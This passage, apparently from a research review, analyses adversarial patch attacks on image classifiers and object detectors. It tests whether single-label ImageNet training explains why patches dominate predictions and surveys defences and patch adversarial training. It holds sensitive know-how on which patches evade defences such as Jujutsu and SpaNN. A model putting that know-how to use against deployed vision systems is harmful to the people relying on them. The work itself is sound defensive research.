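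The second step matters because a map of an unpatched photograph also has a peak. But it can only test what the first step finds, so it may never test a patch that stays dark on the map. Dutta and Zhang measured how often different patches still made ResNet-50 predict "toaster" after each defence had processed the image. They made the patches without taking the defences into account.

| Patch | Success against Hayes's defence | Success against *Jujutsu* |
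|---|---|---|
| Brown's method | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Karmon's method | 54.0% | 0.3% |
| Patch blended into the photograph | 1.3% | 94.0% |
| Pixels changed by at most 16 levels out of 255 | 79.0% | 95.1% |
| Dutta and Zhang's hard-to-see patch | 89.8% | 99.8% |

Both defences stop Brown's bold patches almost completely and fail against the hard-to-see ones. The results for Hayes's defence are better evidence about maps, because it uses the map to find the area it reconstructs, whereas *Jujutsu* can also fail at its second step. An image-specific patch may have no effect in another photograph, so *Jujutsu* could find the patch and still judge it harmless. Chen and colleagues say they designed the defence for universal patches. The success rates don't show which step failed.

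SpaNN, the 2025 detector that looks for clusters of strong responses in a network's feature maps, avoids one of these weaknesses. A patch that is dark on Grad-CAM can still have long feature vectors, because a vector at right angles to the target's weights adds nothing to the target's map, whatever its length. SpaNN could detect such a patch because it uses the responses themselves. It would have more difficulty with a patch that makes moderate changes at many locations, because these may not form a distinct cluster. Its high detection rate for ordinary patches therefore doesn't show how well it would detect patches optimised to spread their effect.

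Defences such as PatchCleanser, which try masks over every part of the image, avoid these errors because they don't need a map to locate the patch.

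## The argument that single-label training rewards dominance

Brown and colleagues attributed the success of their patches to the way researchers set up image classification, where a photograph may contain several items but only one label counts as true. They believed that a network therefore "must learn to detect the most 'salient' item in the frame", and that a patch works because it is much more salient than real objects, but they ran no experiment to test this. If they are right, the failure comes from the training, and a different kind of training could remove it regardless of the network's receptive fields and pooling.

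Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Many training photographs show objects from several classes.
2. Training counts only one of those classes as correct.
3. The network therefore learns a contest between regions, which the most salient region wins.
4. A patch can be more salient than any real object.

"Salient" could mean that an object stands out to a person at first glance or that a region produces a strong response in a network. The claim about patches must use the second sense, because a picture of a real toaster is easy for a person to notice but did much worse than the optimised patch. The claim about training fits the first sense more naturally. If labels tend to name whatever stands out to people, a network could learn to respond to it. Researchers can test this by asking people what stands out.

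### How many ImageNet photographs show several classes

ImageNet's labels began as search terms. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the collectors entered the names of each class into image search engines, in several languages, and showed the results to crowd workers. The workers checked whether each photograph contained an object of that class, and their instructions encouraged them to accept it regardless of clutter or the number of objects. Every photograph thus had its label before anyone looked at it, and the workers could reject that label but couldn't suggest a better one.

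In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people relabel 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each class. They collected candidate labels from the top five predictions of ten networks, and workers removed the unlikely ones. Other workers then chose one label for each distinct object and identified the main object. By this method, 2,156 photographs (21.6%) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes.

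Objects from some classes naturally appear together. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a desk photograph labeled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and the desk.

Other estimates depend on who did the labelling and what they counted. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports about 29%, but this includes photographs of a single object that fits two synonymous classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The figure also seems to cover only the half of the validation set that was sent to annotators, since the team kept the original label wherever all their networks agreed with it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) applies the same labels to the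 whole set and gets about 16%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. Its trained annotators found several classes in 33.3% of all 50,000 validation photographs, partly because the first version of their instructions asked for every visible object.

The first premise therefore holds for between a sixth and a third of the photographs. However, these studies all examined the validation set, and the premise is about training. Tsipras's group argue that both sets should have the same faults because the same procedure produced them. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but Kisel's group found that the two sets sometimes differ. For instance, the "canoe" class is mostly canoes in the training set but entirely kayaks in the validation set.

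The second premise is true by design, because the usual training loss treats one class as right and the other 999 as wrong. The ImageNet challenge let classifiers submit five guesses, which Tsipras and colleagues describe as a response to photographs with several objects, but this affected only the scoring.

### Whether the label names the most prominent object

For 650 of the 2,156 photographs with several objects, most annotators in the Tsipras study chose a main object that differed from the ImageNet label. For example, some photographs were labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked military helmet, but people considered the uniform to be the main object. Volkov and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their larger set. They write that the search query typically determines which of several objects gives a photograph its label, and that this object is often not the visually dominant one. They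 also judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong.

A network that always named the most prominent object would get most of those 650 photographs wrong. The networks in the Tsipras study instead predicted the ImageNet label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. The researchers suggest that the networks learned a pattern in the dataset: uniforms are common in photographs from the "pickelhaube" class, but helmets are uncommon in photographs from the "military uniform" class. When a photograph contains both, "pickelhaube" is therefore the better guess, whichever object is larger.

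Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern by comparing networks with an imaginary classifier that knows every correct label for a photograph and picks one at random. For "desktop computer", this classifier would match the ImageNet label only 29.9% of the time, because 87% of those photographs also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. VGG16 matched the label 60.0% of the time, and two more accurate networks matched it 71.1% of the time. This result alone doesn't rule out a preference for prominent objects, because a network with that preference would also beat random choice if the computer was usually the most prominent object on the desk. The 650 photographs are better evidence because their labels don't name the most prominent object.

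These findings weaken the idea that ImageNet's labels teach visual dominance itself. To reduce its loss, a network has to predict which search term would have found the photograph. That term often refers to the most prominent object, but sometimes to a small and distinctive one. The network can learn from this an order of priority among classes.

Such priorities might still help a patch. Photographs like those of the helmet could train a network to let a small region overrule a large one, which is closer to what a patch does than a preference for prominent objects would be. But this explanation differs from Brown's, and it implies that a patch should work better when its target class is one that usually supplies the label in mixed photographs.

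There is also evidence on the other side. In the remaining 1,506 photographs with several objects, no majority preferred an object other than the labelled one. The labelled object also tends to be large. Russakovsky and colleagues report that it fills 35.8% of the image in the average class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. Models also favour large objects, which Volkov's group calls a strong saliency bias. When the group tested ten models on the 16,666 photographs with several labels, the models named the largest object 50% to 59% of the time and the fifth-largest, where there was one, only 8% to 10% of the time.

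ImageNet's labels may not cause that bias, because models that don't depend on them have it too. When the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 gave a correct answer for these photographs, it named the largest object 66% of the time, compared with 65% for EVA-02, the most accurate of the models with supervised ImageNet training. Picking at random among the correct labels would give roughly 39%. Large objects may be easier to recognise, or any model that has to give one answer may tend to name the largest object it recognises. Size is also an imperfect measure of prominence, since the annotators marked a small hockey puck as dominant in one photograph but not a doormat that filled most of another.

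### The gradient for a photograph of two objects

The premise that training creates a contest can be checked against the loss itself. Let $q_k$ be 1 for the labelled class $y$ and 0 for every other class. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

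Training changes the weights to move each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) points out that this raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers all the others.

Suppose a photograph labelled "banana" shows a banana and a toaster on a kitchen table. The network gives "banana" 60%, "toaster" 30%, and the other 998 classes 10% between them. The gradient is −0.4 for "banana", +0.3 for "toaster", and about +0.0001 for the average absent class. "Toaster" thus receives three quarters of the total downward push, even though the photograph shows a toaster. Training pushes an unlabelled object's score down harder the more confidently the network recognises it.

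The main alternative is a separate yes-or-no question for each class. The network converts each logit into its own probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and these probabilities don't have to add up to one. *Deep Patch Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Classification and Discovery* (2017) uses this loss for photographs with several objects. Its gradient looks almost the same:

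$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \sigma(z_k) - q_k$$

The difference is that $q_k$ can now be 1 for several classes. The table shows the gradients for the kitchen photograph under both losses, with probabilities of 60% and 30% in every row. A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| Loss | Labels given | Gradient for "banana" | Gradient for "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | "Banana" | −0.4 | +0.3 |
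| Softmax | Both, with half the weight each | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Yes-or-no | "Banana" | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Yes-or-no | Both | −0.4 | −0.7 |

If softmax is replaced but the missing label isn't added, training still pushes the "toaster" score down. If the label is added but softmax is kept, training raises "toaster" and lowers "banana" until each reaches 50%. Both scores can keep rising only if the labels are complete and the model is trained with yes-or-no losses.

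When the photograph has only one label, the two losses give the same gradients at first but can lead to different results. With softmax, raising only the "banana" logit reduces the probability of "toaster", so the gradient that lowers the "toaster" logit shrinks even if that logit never falls. With yes-or-no losses, this gradient shrinks only when the "toaster" logit itself falls. Softmax therefore lets a network keep strong evidence for the unlabelled object, as long as the evidence for the labelled one is stronger.

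Networks trained on single labels still seem to keep some evidence of other objects in an image. Beyer's group found that second and third predictions were correct less often than first ones, but far more often than chance. In the Tsipras study, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on photographs with several objects, but this gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object present. Many of the apparent errors had correctly named another object in the picture.

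Softmax training also favours a large lead for the labelled class's logit over the others. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) notes that the loss approaches its minimum only as that logit far exceeds all the others, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Its remedy, label smoothing, moves a small part of the target from the labelled class to the rest. If 10% of the target is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the lead that minimises the loss is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared a ResNet-50 variant trained with and without smoothing and found that smoothing brought the leads close to the theoretical value and produced fewer extreme ones.

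This pressure exists even when a photograph shows only one object, so it doesn't depend on the premise that many photographs show several. It may link single-label training to large logits more directly than competition between objects does. But it applies to the total for each class, and a large total can come from one region or many.

### Competing classes and competing regions

Brown's argument needs a contest between regions, whereas softmax creates one between classes. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient with respect to the feature vector in row $i$ and column $j$ of a 7-by-7 map is

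$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_{ij}} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,w_k$$

The right-hand side is the same at every location. Training on the kitchen photograph pushes all 49 feature vectors towards "banana" and away from "toaster", including the vectors over the toaster. The network can reduce its loss equally well by adding 20 to the local logit for "banana" at one location or by adding 1 at each of twenty locations. No term in the loss favours or discourages concentrated evidence.

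The loss doesn't always favour a clear winner. Imagine a group of kitchen photographs that the network can't tell apart, 80% labelled "banana" and 20% "toaster". The average gradient for "banana" is $p - 0.8$, which is zero when the network gives "banana" a probability of 80%. The ideal lead is then $\ln 4$, about 1.4, whereas Brown's sticker gave "toaster" a lead of at least 4.6. If the labels were evenly divided, the ideal result would be a tie. A decisive choice reduces the loss only if something in the photograph predicts the label. A large network can also produce larger leads on training photographs by memorising their individual labels, but those leads needn't carry over to new photographs.

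Single-label training rewards the right total, however the network reaches it, and does not limit how much one region can contribute. This weaker claim fits the mathematics better than the claim that a network *must* learn to detect the most salient item, which is too strong. Without such a limit, a patch could dominate the prediction even if the network has learned no preference for salient objects.

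The claim that the patch wins because it is salient also requires a measure of salience other than the score. If "salient" only means "producing the highest score", the claim restates the result. The length of the feature vectors is one candidate, and Yu's measurements on ResNet-50 support the claim in that sense. However, an attacker optimises the patch against the finished network and will look for strong responses regardless of how the network was trained. The patch could therefore be more salient than any real object even if training never involved a contest between objects.

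### Three meanings of "single-label"

The phrase "single-label training" covers three choices that researchers can change separately. Annotators record one class for each photograph, softmax makes the classes compete for a fixed total of probability, and users take one answer from the classifier. Each of these could explain why a patch dominates the classifier's output, and each explanation leads to different testable predictions.

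If patches work because of incomplete annotation, they should become weaker when annotators label every object in the training photographs, even if the network still uses softmax. They should also be less effective against a network trained only on photographs of single objects, because training would never have lowered the score of a visible object.

If softmax competition causes the dominance, a network with independent outputs should assign high probability to both the patch's class and the real object's class. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) notes that softmax treats classes as mutually exclusive, while sigmoid outputs score each class independently. According to *SIDE* (2025), softmax classifiers tend to give nearly all the probability to one class even when several similar classes are present. Suppose "banana" has a logit of 5 and a patch raises the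 logit of "toaster" from 0 to 10. With softmax over these two classes, the probability of "banana" falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. With sigmoid outputs, it stays at 99.3% and "toaster" rises to nearly 100%.

This prediction holds only if the patch outweighs the banana's features without weakening them. If it weakens them, the "banana" score will fall with both softmax and sigmoid outputs, so comparing the two would help show whether the patch outweighs the features or weakens them. Replacing softmax with sigmoids in an already trained network wouldn't be a fair test, though. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a network trained with it has no fixed level at which a logit means "yes".

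The requirement to give a single answer is an incomplete explanation, because a network under that requirement could just as well answer "banana". If the requirement is the cause, the training hardly matters, since even a network that recognised both objects perfectly would have to leave one out. The real object should then still rank near the top, usually among the five highest-scoring classes.

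Brown and colleagues expected that an object detector or a segmentation model would classify a toaster patch as a toaster, and that the patch would not affect the model's predictions for the rest of the image. This follows naturally from their argument, but confirming it would not show which of the three choices matters, because a detector typically differs from a classifier in all of them. It learns from photographs with several labelled objects, scores many candidate regions separately, and can report more than one object. If the patch made the detector miss objects elsewhere in the image, that would count against all three as complete explanations, since the detector isn't required to give a single answer.

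A more informative experiment would change one of the three at a time on the same photographs. ImageNet already has some of the data for this. For the challenge's detection task, annotators marked every object from 200 classes in the validation and test photographs, and 77% of those photographs came from the single-label part of the challenge.

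## Evidence for and against the single-label explanation

If training on photographs of several objects causes one region to dominate a classifier's prediction, a classifier trained on photographs of single objects should be much harder to fool with a patch. CIFAR-10 allows a rough test because its images mostly show one object, so training rarely requires the network to ignore a second object from another of its classes.

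### Patches on single-object images

Yu and colleagues made universal patches for the class "dog" and tested them on an undefended ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 28.1% with Brown's method and to 27.2% with Karmon's. A patch that made the network label every image "dog" would leave accuracy at about 10%, because a tenth of the test images show dogs. The network therefore still classified roughly a fifth of the other images correctly.

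The paper doesn't give the size of these patches or compare them with a grey square, and in such a small image a patch could easily hide much of the object. Occlusion can't explain all of the lost accuracy, though. Without changing the labels, feature norm clipping raised accuracy to 54.7%, even with patches optimised against the clipped network, and masking the strongest window of evidence raised it to 54.6%. A patch hides just as much of the object from the defended networks, so a large part of the original loss must have come from the patch's content.

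Patches also fool classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, whose images typically show one object, so the failure does not require training photographs with several objects. Patches reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, where ResNet-50's fell to 0.3%, but the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so the gap is poor evidence that competing objects matter. CIFAR-10 classifiers are still trained with one label per image and a softmax, and they still give one answer, so the CIFAR-10 result is evidence only against the idea that patches exploit unlabelled objects in the training photographs.

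A network might instead learn from mixed photographs that some classes usually supply the label. If so, patches targeting those classes should work better. Yu's group tested four target classes on the clipped ResNet-50. Accuracy under attack ranged from 55.7% for "paper towel" to 63.3% for "water jug", with "toaster" at 58.3%. The target class makes some difference, but four classes are too few to link that difference to the labels.

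### A toaster patch in front of a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it a class. Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the picture normally.

An early test seemed to support the single-label explanation. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) put Brown's toaster patch into a scene, and the detector Faster R-CNN still found all the objects. But this is a single example, and the patch was made for classifiers, so it may have failed to transfer to a detector. The example also can't confirm that a detector reports a toaster, because the detectors in the rest of the study were trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, which don't include toasters.

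Liu and colleagues then made patches for the detectors themselves. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. A 20-by-20-pixel patch in the top left corner, optimised to look like a television, lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to 0.98. In the example photographs, the detector reported only the television.

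Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that this attack was seriously flawed because its pixel values could fall outside the range of any real image. They repeated the attack on another detector, YOLOv3, and compared it with their own.

| Patch | mAP, any pixel values, fixed corner | mAP, valid pixel values, random position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
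| Liu's method | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter's method | 0.25 | 13.8 |

When restricted to valid pixel values, Liu's patch did little more damage than a random image. Lee and Kolter attribute this to the difference between Liu's training objective and their own. Liu's method trains the patch on a target that contains only one object, the patch itself, so hiding other objects does little to improve the objective. They often saw the detector report the patch with high confidence and still find the other objects, which is close to what Brown's group predicted. Lee and Kolter's method instead trains the patch to cause errors on the real objects, and it made the detector miss most of them.

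Brown's prediction therefore seems roughly right for a patch optimised only to be recognised as an object, but wrong as a general claim about detectors. Lee and Kolter accept part of the single-label explanation. They suggest that a patch works on classifiers partly because a classifier reports only one class, so a patch that places a "deep net toaster" in the image can override the others.

### Effects at a distance

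Neither study cleanly shows that a patch hides distant objects. A detector's score drops when it reports a television that isn't there, even if it misses nothing, and a randomly placed patch may cover an object. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They kept the patch in the top left corner, where its 100 by 100 pixels covered just under 6% of the image. They used only photographs in which no object of the attacked class touched the patch, and they ignored false detections at the patch.

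Universal patches, one for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and each designed to hide all objects of its class, lowered the average score of the detector YOLOv2 from 76.9 to 56.2. Patches made for single photographs lowered the score from 76.0 to 55.4, while a white square, random noise and a picture of an ordinary object in the same corner each changed it by less than half a point. The loss must therefore come from the effect of the patches' optimised content on objects elsewhere in the image.

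Labels alone don't easily explain this, because the training photographs had boxes for the objects in them, and nothing required the detector to choose between the patch and a distant aeroplane. Softmax competition can't fully explain it either. YOLOv2 gives each possible box a separate score for whether it contains any object, so one box's score doesn't have to fall when another's rises. When Saha and colleagues optimised patches to lower these scores, the detector's result still fell from 76.0 to 58.5.

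They also changed the detector in three ways that limit its use of distant context, and tested each version with universal patches.

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP, no patch | mAP, with patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Penalty in training for influence from outside an object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Training photographs with objects pasted in from other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
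| Later filters reduced to 1×1 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0.0 |

The last row shows most clearly that, for these attacks, the size of the receptive field matters far more than how many labels a photograph has. Narrower filters shrank the receptive field, and the patch stopped having any effect even though the annotations were the same. The smaller network was also much less accurate, but that doesn't explain why a patch in the corner did no harm at all.

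Training still matters, since the pasted objects cut the patch's effect to about a quarter without any change to the architecture. A detector evidently learns from its training photographs how much to rely on an object's surroundings. The attack's effect also varied greatly by class. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79.3 to 29.7, while the score for dining tables hardly changed. Detecting aeroplanes may depend more on the background, but the test set had only 68 photographs of them.

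An attacker has limited control over objects far from the patch. Saha and colleagues tried to make the detector assign every object in a photograph to one chosen class. Even with a patch made for each photograph, they scored 18.6 on a scale where 0 is the score without the patch and 100 is a perfect attack. Hiding a distant object from the detector seems easier than changing the class it assigns to that object.

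Physical tests give mixed results. Lee and Kolter's printed patch hid objects from a detector using a webcam, but it had less influence on distant objects and failed on those with the highest detection confidence. This is the pattern expected from effective receptive fields. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), researchers fixed four-foot-wide patches to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They expected the patches to hide neighbouring objects, but found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

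Some larger tests can't settle whether the single-label explanation is right because of what they measure. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, scores an attack by whether the detector reports an object at the patch's location, so it doesn't test whether the detector misses other objects. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks*, added a moving patch to driving videos, and the mAP of YOLOv5s fell from 46 to 22. The patch could pass in front of other objects, so some of that drop may be due to occlusion.

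### Networks trained on captions

CLIP uses captions instead of class labels. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together to give matching images and captions similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the user compares its vector with those of phrases such as "an image of a banana" and picks the closest. A caption can mention several objects, so the training data is less restrictive than ImageNet's single labels.

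Competition remains, however. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$ in a batch of $b$ pairs, and let $\tau$ be a learned constant. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, give the loss, which in this notation is

$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{k}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

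The first term is ordinary softmax cross-entropy with captions in place of classes. Suppose one photograph is captioned "a banana beside a toaster" and another is captioned "a toaster on a shelf". Training lowers the similarity between the first photograph and the second caption, even though the first photograph shows a toaster.

Universal patches work on CLIP too. Huang and colleagues optimised patches against groups of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders and tested them on nine others, using eight classification datasets. The average success rates were 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0%, counting any wrong class as a success. Their paper is mainly about faint noise over the whole image and gives much less detail about the patches. They let the optimiser choose each patch's shape and only penalised its size. The penalty was weakest for the patch that reached 96.0%, so it may have been much larger than the others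 and hidden much of the scene.

One of the nine test encoders, SigLIP, was trained with a sigmoid loss, which treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no match. The best patch succeeded 99.9% of the time on average on ImageNet. If that is an average over all nine encoders, as in the paper's other tests, the rate for SigLIP can't have been below about 98.6%, even if the patch fooled the other eight every time. Removing softmax competition from training evidently didn't protect SigLIP. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the patch's size is unknown and the classification test still required a single answer. The test also can't show whether the real object's score fell or another class merely overtook it.

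### Several labels for each photograph

A more direct approach is to keep ImageNet's photographs and improve their labels. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this for the whole training set in *Re-labeling ImageNet*. They took a large classifier trained on extra data, removed its final average pooling, and used the class scores at each location as a map of labels. Training normally uses random crops of each photograph, so their method averages the label map over each crop and converts the result into probabilities for several classes.

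They then trained ResNet-50 on the same photographs with different versions of these labels.

| Labels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% |
| One machine-made label for the whole photograph | 77.5% |
| Several labels for the whole photograph | 78.5% |
| One label for each crop | 78.4% |
| Several labels for each crop | 78.9% |

This comparison nearly tests the single-label explanation, since only the labels change, but the table covers only accuracy on ordinary photographs. Yun and colleagues also report gains on several robustness benchmarks, though these may not carry over to a universal patch optimised against the network. All five versions also use softmax cross-entropy, so raising the probability of one class still lowers the combined probability of the others.

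The study does suggest another way labels could matter. It estimates that 8% of random crops don't overlap the labelled object at all, and only 23.5% match the object's box reasonably well. The usual training therefore sometimes applies the label "banana" to a crop that shows only the table. This may teach the network to rely on context, which would give a patch more influence over distant features. If so, labelling each crop should help more than adding labels for the whole photograph, even when every photograph shows a single object. Saha's results with pasted objects make this plausible, but they come from a detector rather than a classifier.

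Yun's group reached 80.2% by combining their labels with CutMix, which changes the images as well. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and divides the label between the two classes according to area. A network trained this way learns to give a pasted region influence roughly in proportion to its size, whereas a successful patch has far more influence than its size would justify. The standard training recipe for DeiT includes CutMix, so the ResNet-50 that Gu's group trained with DeiT's settings had probably seen many such images. Small image-specific patches still fooled it about 31% of the time. Determining whether CutMix helped would require a comparison with the same network trained without it.

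### Separate losses for each class

In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) changed the loss on a large scale, comparing softmax with a separate yes-or-no loss for each of 11,221 classes on the same photographs. The extra labels were only broader names for the same object, so a swan was also labeled a bird and an animal, but a toaster beside a banana would still have no label. The networks with separate losses did worse when retrained for other tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of training thousands of separate outputs at once. A comparison of the two losses on images with patches would have to rule out this general loss of quality as the cause of any difference.

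Multi-label classifiers, which output every class they detect, are also vulnerable. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) treats patches as a threat to these classifiers and extends certified defences like PatchCleanser to them. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) evaluates nine attacks meant to maximise the number of labels a classifier outputs, but these attacks don't use patches. Neither result shows whether a small region dominates a network more or less easily after multi-label training than after single-label training on the same images.

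GAIN, the VGG-based network that Subramanya's group attacked, may be the closest existing case. PASCAL VOC photographs have labels for several classes, and GAIN's published design uses a separate loss for each class. Yet most of the universal patches made for it caused their class to rank first in at least 93% of photographs. If the group used that design unchanged, neither complete labels nor separate losses prevent a patch's class from ranking first. But the group recorded only which class ranked first, and a multi-label network could rank "cow" first because of a patch and still correctly detect a person beside the patch.

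### The experiment that would decide the matter

For a decisive test, researchers could train four copies of one network, such as ResNet-50, on the same photographs. Two would learn from one label per photograph and two from complete labels. Within each pair, one network would use softmax and the other a separate loss for each class. The researchers would then optimise universal patches against each network, for several target classes and patch sizes, and compare their effects with those of grey squares. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

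The measurements should include the real object's logit as well as the class that ranks first.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Complete labels weaken the patch under both losses | Unlabelled objects in training photographs |
| Separate losses weaken the patch with both sets of labels | Competition between classes during training |
| The patch's class ranks first in all four networks, but the real object's logit hardly changes | The need to give one answer, combined with large features |
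| The real object's logit falls sharply in all four networks | The patch's reach |

More than one of these results could occur together. Raising the score for "toaster" is enough to displace "banana" when the network outputs a single label, but not when it outputs a separate yes or no for each class. The researchers should therefore make one set of patches that only raise the target's score and another that also lower the real object's score. Otherwise, a network trained with separate losses might look robust only because the attacker never tried to lower the real object's score.

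The same networks could show whether labels affect the magnitude of local features. If single-label training encourages large local features, the ratio that Yu's group measured at 3.4 in ResNet-50 should be lower in the networks trained with complete labels or separate losses.

### What labels add to reach and magnitude

Without that experiment, the single-label account is best supported as an explanation of the output. A classifier that returns only one label can't return "banana" once "toaster" scores higher, whereas a detector can output both. This explains why a successful patch seems to erase the rest of the scene, even if the network still holds good evidence for the other objects.

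Single-label training doesn't explain why such a small region scores so high. Brown tested a picture of a real toaster on a network with the same labels, loss and need for one answer, and the network rarely predicted "toaster". The difference must lie in the features that the optimised pixels produce. Clipping those features restores much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the labels unchanged, and the search found no comparable result for changing the labels alone. Labels may still influence how large those features become or how far their effects spread, but for now that is a hypothesis. The evidence that size and spread matter comes from experiments that changed them directly.

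## What training on patches changes

Researchers can also train a network on photographs that have adversarial patches pasted into them but keep their correct labels. A photograph of a banana with a toaster patch on it is still labeled "banana", so the loss is high when the network answers "toaster", and training pushes it to answer "banana". Several networks trained this way resist patches that used to fool them almost every time, but how they changed internally is much less clear.

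### A search at every step

Patch adversarial training combines two problems. The inner one is to find the patch that does the most damage to the current network, and the outer one is to adjust the weights so that the network answers correctly despite that patch. For universal patches, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, give a formula that amounts to

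$$\min_\theta\ \max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,t}\big[L(\theta, A(x,p,t), y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $A(x,p,t)$ is photograph $x$ with patch $p$ at a random position $t$, $y$ is the correct class, and $L$ is the loss.

Training against patches is difficult because every change to the weights can change which patch is most harmful. To test their finished networks, Metzen and colleagues searched for patches in 2,500 steps, using 64 images at each step. Running that search before every training update, which uses 128 images, would make training take more than a thousand times as much computation. Reusing a fixed set of patches takes little computation, but the network can become resistant only to those patches.

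Training on faint noise takes less computation than training on patches, but it is a poor substitute. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a face classifier to resist faint noise and then tested it with universal patches covering 5% of the image. It classified 48% of the faces correctly, compared with 81% for the same network without this training. The training helped only when the patches covered 15% or more of the image.

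### Four shortcuts

Wu and colleagues replace the universal patch with a rectangle made for a single photograph. They slide a plain grey rectangle over the photograph, keep it where the loss is highest, and then optimise its pixels. In a faster version, they try only the few positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, so the defender doesn't have to guess which class an attacker will choose. Wu and colleagues use rectangles covering about 10% of the image to train a classifier of ten people's faces, and rectangles covering about 5% to train a classifier of 16 kinds of American traffic sign.

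Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimise each patch's position and pixels together. After each change to the pixels, they move the patch two pixels in the direction that raises the loss most, or leave it in place if no direction raises it. They use 8 by 8 pixel patches in 32 by 32 pixel images, and keep the patches off the central 10 by 10 pixels so that the object stays visible. Half of the images in each training batch have no patch.

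Both methods make a separate patch for each photograph, yet they should also protect against universal patches. For any network,

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(p)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_p L(p)\big]$$

The left side is the average loss under the worst single patch, and the right side is the average when each photograph has its own worst patch. The universal patch is one of the options for each photograph, so the right side can't be smaller. This guarantee assumes that the search finds each photograph's worst patch, which a short search usually won't. In practice, the protection carried over to universal patches. For one target class on CIFAR-10, they caused a 74.8% error rate in Rao's ordinary network and 9.1% in the one trained on patches, whose error rate without patches was 8.8%.

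*Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) uses a second network to generate the patches. This generator takes a target class and random numbers and produces a patch in less than a second, whereas Brown's method takes several minutes. Only the generator is trained at first, until its patches succeed about 80% of the time. Training then alternates between the generator and the classifier. The classifier's loss covers photographs with patches, photographs without them, and real photographs of the target classes, so the classifier can't resist patches simply by never predicting those classes. The method took two to three hours to adapt networks already trained on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no work had yet shown adversarial training against patches to be feasible on ImageNet, which seems to overlook this result.

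Metzen and colleagues keep a library of 1,000 patches that changes along with the network. For each training image, they draw five patches at random, choose the most damaging one and improve it for five steps. They train the network on the result and move the stored patch part of the way towards the improved version:

$$P_i \leftarrow (1-\sigma)P_i + \sigma\, p^{*}$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, if the search moves a stored pixel from 0.2 to 0.6, the stored value becomes 0.3. The stored patch thus accumulates changes that worked on many images, so the next search starts from a patch that is already effective. Every stored patch has its own fixed target class, which helps keep the library varied. Training took about two days on one processor, compared with 11 hours without patches.

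The table gives accuracy before and after patch training. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Method and task | Patch area | Clean, before | Clean, after | Patched, before | Patched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
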